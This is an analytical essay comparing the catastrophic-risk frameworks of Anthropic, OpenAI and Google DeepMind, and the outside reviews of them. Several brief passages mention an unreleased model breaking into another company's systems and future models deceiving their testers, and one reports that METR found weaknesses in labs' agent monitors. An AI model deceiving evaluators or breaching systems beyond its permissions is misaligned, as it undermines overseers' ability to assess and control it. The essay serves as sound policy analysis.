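# Whether the detail of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes it stricter than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

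## The three frameworks and four ways a policy can be strict

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, or frameworks, on catastrophic risk. These describe how the companies will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

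All three frameworks address very large harms, including those from biological and chemical weapons and from AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". It leaves the term to its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples.

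At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary, and OpenAI (2025) presented its framework as part of its progress in keeping them. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published frameworks in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

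### How an if-then rule works

The core of a framework is a conditional promise that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. This form is attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does, and because a company that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by promising.

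The reasoning behind such a promise starts with a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, what stops them now, and which of those obstacles an AI system could remove. A common threat model for biological weapons involves a person with some scientific training who lacks a specialist's practical know-how. The company uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which an AI system would remove the obstacle.

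Evaluations then test whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can let a novice build a real weapon as a test, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or trials that compare how novices perform harmless parts of the task with and without the model's help. How well a high score predicts real help to an attacker is a matter of judgment.

If the model has reached the threshold, the company must apply safeguards. Some, such as filters, checks on account holders and usage monitoring, stop users from getting dangerous help. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the model's refusals and run it without filters. Finally, someone has to decide whether the evidence puts the model over the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether training, internal use or release may go ahead.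 Strong safeguards don't help if the evaluation that should trigger them is too easy to stay under, or if the person deciding can dismiss the result of even a sensitive evaluation.

Anthropic built its first framework around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. In the 2023 text, a level described both a class of models and the protections they needed. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous ability. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Version 2.0 separated the two meanings, using capability thresholds to describe models and "ASL Standards" to describe safeguards,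 with one standard for deployment and another for security. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it had not established that the model was over the threshold but could no longer rule it out. Since version 3, the policy has no longer been organized around the levels, though "ASL-3 protections" is still the name of a package of safeguards.

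### One imaginary model in three procedures

Suppose a company has trained a model that, in tests, coaches people with an undergraduate biology degree through most of the steps of making a known and dangerous pathogen.

At Anthropic, the model would meet the threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to apply its ASL-3 protections to such a model, or something at least as robust. These include classifiers, which are AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Vetted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and maintains security controls against theft. It would then explain in a Risk Report, its recurring public assessment, whether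 it thinks the model's benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also recommends that all developers in the industry make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee it. A year earlier, the same finding would have fallen under a more categorical commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards.

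OpenAI's staff would rate the model High in biological and chemical capability if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They would write a Capabilities Report on the test results and a Safeguards Report on the protections, both of which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A High rating requires safeguards against misuse before release and security controls on the weights. If the model could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat, it would be rated Critical, and safeguards would also be required during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards when it published the text.

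Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). An alert on the imaginary model would set off work on safeguards and on a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must approve before wide release. In the September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, most CCLs are only "one important component" of the criteria for accepting a risk, and assessors weigh the rest. The April 2026 version also raised the security required against misuse. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, the new standard takes the second level on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

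The imaginary model gets broadly the same treatment under all three frameworks: tests, filters, security for its weights, and a decision made inside the company. The frameworks differ in the wording of particular clauses, which has changed often.

### Which versions are in force

| Company | Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, built on AI Safety Levels |
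| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguard standards |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| Anthropic | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026 | Clarified or revised thresholds; more say for an oversight trust over external review |
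| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | In force |
| OpenAI | First version | December 2023 | Four risk levels, from Low to Critical |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Keeps only High and Critical; in force, with a rewrite announced |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version, built on CCLs |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Adds recommended security levels |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Sharper CCL definitions; fuller account of risk assessment |
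| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains; latest known version |

Anthropic's current version is the easiest to establish because the company keeps a public log with marked-up copies of most revisions. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated that page, on 2 December. In July 2026, the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* was 3.1.

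It is less clear which version of OpenAI's framework is in force. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework and that it would revise the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and dated most of the old text to 2023, which understates how much OpenAI changed in April 2025. OpenAI was still using the old text when it released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) classed the model as Critical under the Preparedness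 Framework. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so it is best to treat version 2 as still in force. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of that document.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, while OpenAI has published two of its framework. This could mean that Anthropic takes its text more seriously or that it finds the text easier to change. Some of the revisions are just the maintenance that exact wording requires. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in its log that readers had noticed this could mean either a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve or a doubling in researchers'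 productivity. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the pace of capability improvement.

### Specificity, stringency, discretion and binding force

People who call one framework "stricter" than another may mean any of four properties, and a framework can have one without the others.

Specificity is how precisely a rule defines its trigger and the required response, so that outsiders could agree on whether the company kept it. Stringency is how much the rule demands, meaning how early it applies and how strong the required response is. Suppose a company promises, "If a model correctly answers 95 of these 100 published virology questions, we will post a warning on our website within 30 days." This rule is very specific, since anyone with access to the model could check compliance in an afternoon, but it demands very little. Now suppose a rival promises to "stop all work on any model that might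 meaningfully help someone planning mass harm, until we are confident it is safe". This rule is very stringent, because a possibility of harm is enough to halt all work on the model. But two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the rival had broken it, because they could interpret "might", "meaningfully" and "confident" differently.

Discretion is the freedom a text leaves company leaders to decide whether a rule applies or whether they have satisfied it. Exact wording can create as much discretion as vague wording like that of the rival's promise. For example, adding "unless the chief executive considers a warning unnecessary" to the virology rule would remove the duty without making the rule any vaguer.

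Binding force is how hard it is for the company to waive, reinterpret or rewrite a rule that has become inconvenient, and what the company suffers if it breaks the rule. A rule that the company can change only after a board vote and a period of public notice binds more than one that a policy team can edit on its own. A company that breaks a rule may get bad press, lose staff who joined because of the promise, or be fined if the law allows it. The wording of the rule may not show any of this.

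Real clauses mix these properties, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy shows. Among the threats it addressed, the ASL-3 Security Standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change minor. It arguably made the boundary clearer, but it also made the standard less demanding. By contrast, Google DeepMind added insiders a year later to the threats its security must withstand, although "insider" may well cover less in one document than in the other.

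Still, critics, employees and regulators can only catch a company breaking a rule if they can tell what would count as breaking it, so exact wording ought to make a breach riskier for the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint, that the sections on safeguards don't indicate how sure OpenAI must be that a protection works, and that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment". But exact wording also lets a company see well in advance when a rule is going to hurt it. If the company can amend its own framework, it then has both a motive and the time to do so.

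### Why Anthropic's text has its reputation

Anthropic's framework is known for its detail partly because of its length and record-keeping, and partly because it has numerical thresholds. For example, version 3.4 counts the threshold for automated AI research as met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of that research. "Dramatically" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In the company's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years compound to 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled pace would mean roughly an 81-fold gain within one year. The baseline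 pace must be the fastest seen over an extended period, covering at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

Few rules in this field are so exact. But the same threshold also requires it to be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. The figures leave less to dispute, but Anthropic's researchers and managers would still have to judge whether this condition is met, because it can't be calculated.

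Some of the most detailed measures Anthropic has published have never been commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3, with four layers of protection against misuse and seventeen kinds of security control, including fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeps of the premises for surveillance devices. It introduced all of these as "non-binding descriptions". OpenAI has put some of its most exact rules outside its framework. Under its August 2026 statement, when automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is specific and fairly demanding, but anyone comparing only the framework documents would miss it.

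Anthropic's policy is therefore more detailed than its rivals', though not in every area, and detail is only one of the four ways a policy can be strict. That detail may have held Anthropic to something its rivals escaped, or it may only have described the company's own judgment at greater length. Which is true depends on what Anthropic did when a precise rule became hard to keep. The detail had some effect if Anthropic delayed a model, or paid for a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped, because the text left it no other option. If the company reinterpreted or rewrote the rule first, the precision bound it less than it appeared to, though it did let outsiders see the change.

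## Two reviews against UK government guidance, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's policy was less than six weeks old when outsiders first compared it with its rivals' plans. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. The companies published their answers on 27 October, the same day the government published its own list of safety practices. That list gave reviewers a standard that no single company had designed. Within days, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, published scores for six companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, followed in March 2024 with a closer study of Anthropic's policy alone.

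### The government's 42 practices

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) contains 42 practices in nine areas. Security has eight, responsible capability scaling has seven and preventing misuse has six. Model evaluations, research on risks and control of training data have four each. Information sharing, handling vulnerability reports and labelling AI-generated material have three each. Many leading companies had already made promises in six of these areas in July 2023, and responsible capability scaling was one of the three that the government added.

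Responsible capability scaling covers the same ground as the companies' frameworks. A company that followed all seven practices would assess a model's risks before developing it and before releasing it. It would decide in advance which levels of risk were too high, commit to particular protections at each level, and check how much risk remained with those protections in place. It would match the protections to the stage of the model's life, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights it has released. It would also prepare to pause, for example by warning customers that they might lose access. Finally, it would share its assessments with governments and other companies, make named people accountable for key decisions, and let outsiders verify that it was following its own policy.

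The government wanted thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. But it accepted that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably. It therefore suggested that companies set lower "buffer" thresholds, so that they would act before a model reached the dangerous level, and consider expert forecasts and any surprises from open-ended testing. A company that took this advice would have exact rules but would still need judgment in cases the rules didn't cover.

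The practices on the UK Government's list were voluntary. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the press release that accompanied the list, officials wrote that "safety best practices have not yet been established" for the most advanced AI. The list was a "potential menu", and the government thought companies were best placed to decide which items applied to them. A high score against it therefore meant that a company agreed with a collection of promising ideas, some of which might not work.

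### How Anthropic came first

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) reported the Leverhulme scores in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen researchers, whose backgrounds included AI regulation, forecasting and language model security, compared each company's answers with the 42 practices. They gave 2 points if a company met a practice, 1 if it maybe did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score. The reviewers published percentages, and the points below are calculated from them.

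| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Control of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security and misuse |

Anthropic led Google DeepMind by six points and OpenAI by seven, and scaling alone was worth 14 points. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic did particularly well on scaling "as the only company to have yet published a policy". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's answer to the government on this area, described the policy the company had published the month before, including its promise to pause. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could only describe plans, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's plans.

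The reviewers' article gives only totals and leaves the individual scores to a spreadsheet, but the totals show that a small difference in one area could account for Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic fully met all seven scaling practices and its rivals got a "maybe" on each, it would have led them by seven points in that area. Across the other eight areas, Google DeepMind would then have been one point ahead of Anthropic, and OpenAI would have been level with it.

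The reviewers' comments suggest that the real gap on scaling was about this large or larger. Google DeepMind lost 21 points in all. If it "mainly" lost them on scaling, meaning more than half, it lost at least 11 there and at most 10 elsewhere. Anthropic lost 15 in all, so it could have beaten Google DeepMind elsewhere only by losing at least 6 of the 14 scaling points, which is hard to reconcile with having done particularly well on scaling. The same calculation for OpenAI gives the same result. The reviewers may have used "mainly" more loosely, so this isn't proof, but Anthropic probably ranked first because it published first.

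Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing first, because anyone could hold it to what it had published, whereas a company can quietly weaken a plan that nobody outside has seen. But publishing first doesn't mean that Anthropic's rules were stricter than the ones its rivals were writing.

Some of those plans were fairly developed. Google DeepMind (2023) told the government that it was exploring sorting models into risk categories. It would assign each model a category before training, using the performance of similar models to predict how the new one would perform and allowing a margin for error. During training, it would check that the model wasn't greatly exceeding the prediction. A team that wanted to relax the protections afterwards would have to go to an expert committee. OpenAI (2023) was also still developing its framework, and avoided the word "scaling" in the name because better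 algorithms can make a model far more capable without an increase in scale.

OpenAI published that framework about seven weeks after the review. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would release only models it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below "critical". The Leverhulme reviewers had marked OpenAI down partly because it hadn't clarified whether it would set thresholds in advance or prepare to pause, so they would presumably have scored it higher in January than they did in October.

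The scoring had other weaknesses. Every practice counted equally, so a company could earn as many points for exploring a database of AI-generated content as for committing to protections at each risk threshold. All six companies got full marks for conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. None of the six had invited outsiders to examine its training data or was ready to withdraw a model quickly if people seriously misused it.

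The companies also wrote their answers before the list was public. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the list was published. The government showed companies the list in advance but didn't say when. Anthropic seems to have taken the question about data to mean only its users' data, so it wrote nothing about how it collects or audits training data in general, and it may have lost points for things it was doing. The review therefore measured how well a company's written answers matched the list, which could understate the company's practice as easily as overstate it.

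### A different ranking of the same answers

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), read the same answers at the time of the summit. MIRI is a non-profit that favors an indefinite halt to progress toward AI smarter than humans. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI close behind and Google DeepMind much lower. Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Both put OpenAI well ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Leverhulme reviewers had found almost no difference between the two.

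The reviewers answered different questions. MIRI pointed out that the Leverhulme group asked only whether a policy satisfied the government's requests, not whether the policy was good. Soares thought all the policies were far from adequate and would have given every company an F.

Soares didn't have a strong reason for preferring Anthropic to OpenAI. In its policy, Anthropic seemed to him to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously and give it "more lip service", but he had only skimmed the documents and said he might have missed the same seriousness in OpenAI's answer. Gray, who had read them more closely, persuaded him to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft, partly because Google DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons and Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophes at all.

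Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from comparing such documents. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another offered $20,000. He asked whether the difference mattered, and whether a company that gave no figure was offering more or less. Although these figures are specific, readers can learn almost nothing from them about how safe either company is. He thought a serious evaluation would have to consider the companies' track records. He also thought the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI would depend on OpenAI's framework, which nobody outside the company could yet read.

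Soares's objection was more basic and applied to Anthropic's policy as much as to any other. Companies were building more powerful systems by default, and even the most conscientious gave only "vague conditions under which they'll stop scaling". He would have preferred them not to scale by default, and to name the conditions under which they would need to. A company could adopt all seven of the government's scaling practices without changing that default. Soares also wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company, so that the public wouldn't have to rely on the companies' assurances.

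### IAPS's closer study of Anthropic

Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, examined only scaling, one of the nine areas, in detail. They counted 27 concrete recommendations in that part of the government's list. Four IAPS researchers each picked six that they considered essential, meaning that any scaling policy without them would fail to significantly reduce catastrophic risk. After discussing their disagreements, they kept the recommendations that at least two researchers supported. This left eight, which became seven when they combined two on risk thresholds. They then judged Anthropic's 2023 policy on each in words, without a score.

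They examined only Anthropic's policy, although OpenAI had published its framework by then. They chose it because it was the original and its concrete commitments let them draw lessons for others. Their findings therefore show how far Anthropic fell short of a standard, but not whether OpenAI fell further short. They would also have had fewer clauses to criticize in a vaguer policy.

The researchers praised Anthropic for committing to particular safeguards at each level and, above all, for committing to results as well as procedures. The policy required Anthropic to keep working until the risk was below a target, rather than just run a set of tests. At ASL-4, it would need positive evidence that a model was safe, instead of tests that found no sign of danger. Anthropic made this promise although nobody yet knew how to produce such evidence. The researchers also wanted other companies to copy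 Anthropic's pause commitment and its plans for carrying out a pause, because delays are expensive and a company that hasn't prepared for one will be less willing to go through with it. They suggested writing the possibility of a pause into contracts with customers and wanted companies to coordinate, since customers might otherwise leave a company that had paused for a less responsible one.

On risk assessment, they liked the combination of forecasting future abilities and testing present ones. They worried, however, that tests reveal only some of what a model can do. They cited an experiment in which a model performed better when the user offered it a $300,000 tip, which suggests that testers can easily miss abilities by asking in the wrong way. Future models might also deceive their testers. In that case, they thought, Anthropic might find it "close to impossible" to make the safety case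 it had promised at ASL-4.

The researchers considered Anthropic's monitoring decent during training but thin after release, when it consisted only of automated detection. Large companies often have security staff on duty around the clock, and they suggested that Anthropic do the same for its more dangerous models.

Anthropic did worst on involving outsiders. Its policy mentioned consulting governments only in an emergency where a reckless developer, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic wanted to loosen its own restrictions in response. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted Anthropic to send governments its test results much earlier, once a model reached something like ASL-3 or ASL-4. Anthropic also planned external audits only from ASL-4. At ASL-3, outside experts would help design the misuse tests, but nobody outside the company had to check the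 results. The researchers thought ASL-4 was too late to start audits, because a model at ASL-3 would already substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They drew a comparison with aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and government inspectors check the manufacturers. Failures in that chain had recently let a panel blow out of an Alaska Airlines plane.

Their longest criticism was that the thresholds were vague. A model would reach ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and would reach ASL-4, under a tentative definition, if AI had become "the primary source" of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. Experts could easily disagree about whether a model had met either description. The vagueness also affected other parts of the policy, because nobody can judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing how much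 risk they are supposed to remove. The policy was already known as the most concrete of its kind, but the thresholds that triggered its other requirements were imprecise.

### What "the primary source of risk" means in numbers

To show how high the ASL-4 threshold was, IAPS compared it with other industries' limits on "societal risk", the risk of single events that kill many people. Regulators often tolerate less of this risk than of isolated deaths, because an accident with many victims usually points to a serious safety failure. In 2023, Anthropic had given thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe, so IAPS looked for limits on events that kill 1,000 people or more.

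Expressing the threshold as a probability requires an estimate of the biological risk from sources other than AI, because AI becomes the primary source roughly when it contributes as much as all the others together. IAPS took that estimate from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which put the chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths at over 1% a year. On that estimate, ASL-4 would begin only when AI was adding a chance of about 1% a year.

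IAPS took the limits from a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues. The most lenient limit was 1 in 10,000 a year, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later made ten times stricter. The strictest was 1 in 10 billion, which the Czech Republic applies to hazardous facilities, although it may be unrealistic for many of them. Anthropic's threshold of 1 in 100 was therefore 100 times the most lenient limit and 100 million times the strictest.

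Regulators often set a second limit, about 100 times lower than the maximum, below which they consider a risk "broadly acceptable". IAPS tentatively proposed that companies put ASL-4 at the maximum and ASL-3 at the broadly acceptable level. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 would put ASL-3 at 1 in a million. The limits would also fall in proportion to the number of deaths, so a company that allowed 1 in 10,000 for events that kill 1,000 people would allow only 1 in 10 million for events that kill a million.

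The comparison makes Anthropic look more reckless than it was. IAPS meant its thresholds to apply to the risk before safeguards, while a regulator's limit for a chemical plant normally applies to the plant with its safety systems working. Anthropic had proposed to wait until the unprotected risk reached a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year before applying its strictest safeguards, not to accept that chance. The ASL-3 safeguards would already be in place by then. A limit for one industrial site also may not suit a model that people use all over the world.

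Even so, if AI added a risk of 1 in 200 a year before safeguards, half the level that would trigger ASL-4, the ASL-3 safeguards would have to remove 98% of it to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Anthropic had not claimed that they could, and without a figure for the risk, outsiders could not check.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

IAPS also objected that the ASL-4 threshold was relative, meaning that it depended on how the risk from AI compared with the risk from everything else. An absolute threshold depends only on how much risk AI adds. As an example of an absolute threshold, IAPS gave a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.

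A relative threshold is a problem because it moves when the risk from other sources changes. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, AI could add almost another 10% before a model reached ASL-4. If governments got much better at preventing biological attacks, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. The baseline is also very uncertain, so an unscrupulous company could use the study with the highest figure to argue that its own model fell short of the threshold.

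Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure, and that some risks may be impossible to estimate even subjectively. A company can test whether a model answers questions about virology, but it can't observe an event that happens once in 10,000 years. They said companies could use descriptive thresholds alongside the numerical ones. They also called their figures very early suggestions. They wanted a government agency or an industry body to work out standard methods eventually, partly because one company's strict thresholds would achieve little if its competitors ignored them.

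This reply only partly succeeds. IAPS wanted numbers because experts could disagree about the word "significant", but they can disagree just as much about whether a model adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Suppose ten groups try to make a biological weapon each year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing thousands of people. The total risk is about 1 in 100 a year, and a model that doubles each group's chances adds another 1 in 100. If only one group tries each year, the same model adds only 1 in 1,000. The model's test results would be the same in both cases. A company that wanted to stay under an absolute threshold could therefore assume fewer attackers, much as it could pick a convenient baseline for a relative one. Under an absolute threshold, though, AI companies still couldn't add more risk just because the world had become more dangerous for other reasons.

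Anthropic did have some thresholds specific enough that two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had reached them. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it counted a model as reaching the ASL-3 boundary for autonomous replication if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where passing meant succeeding in at least one attempt out of ten. But IAPS found it hard to work out what this boundary implied about danger to society. Such a test score is easy to verify but hard to connect to any amount of harm. A probability of catastrophe describes harm directly, but it is almost impossible to verify. A policy could therefore define test scores in detail and still leave open how much risk the company was prepared to run. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later assessed twelve frameworks on this question.

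### Which recommendations Anthropic adopted

Later versions of Anthropic's policy include several changes IAPS had asked for, though IAPS may or may not have influenced them. The clearest example is finer categories of risk. IAPS had complained that a "significant" increase could mean very different things for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. From version 2.0, Anthropic had separate capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research, each of which triggered its own safeguards.

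Anthropic also made some progress on involving outsiders. In version 2.0, it promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, which is close to the early warning IAPS wanted. By spring 2025 it had also committed to publish key evaluation materials, with sensitive details removed, and to seek input from outside experts. Expert input is weaker than the independent check on individual results that IAPS had recommended from ASL-3 onward. Version 3 went further by adding external review.

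Anthropic has not adopted the recommendation that IAPS discussed at most length, because none of its thresholds is a probability of catastrophe. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels", but gave no figure for what was acceptable. The current policy doesn't even include the rough number of deaths from which IAPS started its calculation. The figures Anthropic has added since, such as those for the cost of replacing its researchers and the pace of AI progress, measure what models can do.

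Outside testing also remains partly Anthropic's choice. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, in September 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5. The institute succeeded the one that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the day before the government published its 42 practices.

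## METR's review of what the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets the companies' own documents side by side, whereas the Leverhulme and IAPS reviewers measured companies against a list from the UK government. METR sorts quotations from the documents by subject, so a reader can see how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each word roughly the same rule. It doesn't score or rank the companies, but readers can use the quotations to check Anthropic's reputation for detail clause by clause.

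### METR's part in creating these policies

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, helped invent the kind of policy it reviews. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate non-profit in December 2023. When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that inspired the policy.

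A week later the team published its own account of the idea, now known as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The team wanted a policy to describe the company's current protections and name the specific observations that would show a model was too dangerous for them. The company would also need tests that catch early warning signs, a plan to pause if its protections fell behind, and ways for outsiders to verify that it was keeping its promises. METR hoped that several companies would adopt such policies within months, and that third parties would then compare and criticize them. It expected that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough on their own. In October 2023 it edited the page to clarify that it wasn't offering these policies as a substitute for regulation, because some readers had worried that people would take it that way.

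METR also works with the companies, and has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. In 2026 its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in both. METR therefore knows the companies better than most critics do, but it also has some stake in the success of an approach it started. *Common Elements* compares published texts and doesn't examine whether the companies follow them. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything.

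### Nine elements, present or absent

The first edition, from August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed eight elements that their frameworks shared. METR (2024) updated it that November, and another edition came out in March 2025. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. It lists nine elements because METR now treats halting development and halting deployment separately. METR had listed no newer edition by November 2026.

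For each element, METR explains its purpose, quotes the relevant passages and records which companies' documents contain it. The elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards for deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, the timing of tests, accountability, and procedures for updating the policy. Adding up METR's entries for each company gives these totals:

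| Elements present | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, Nvidia |
| 4 | Cohere |

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks each contain all nine elements. This was almost guaranteed, because METR had compiled the original list from what these three frameworks had in common. The totals are more informative about the other companies. By METR's reading, the Naver, Cohere and Nvidia frameworks have no capability thresholds, so they don't define a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

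An entry in METR's table can represent anything from an exact rule to a loose intention. For example, METR counts Anthropic as having capability thresholds, although the version it quotes had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation and said it would set a threshold later if necessary. OpenAI already had two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind had one. METR mentions the gap in its text, but the table doesn't show that Anthropic, though known for detail, was the least definite of the three on this risk. Similarly, METR's evidence that OpenAI has conditions for halting deployment includes a passage that lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains.

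METR doesn't treat the presence of an element as a sign of quality. It keeps a public index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, where it warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies to adapt, based partly on the common elements, but wrote that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

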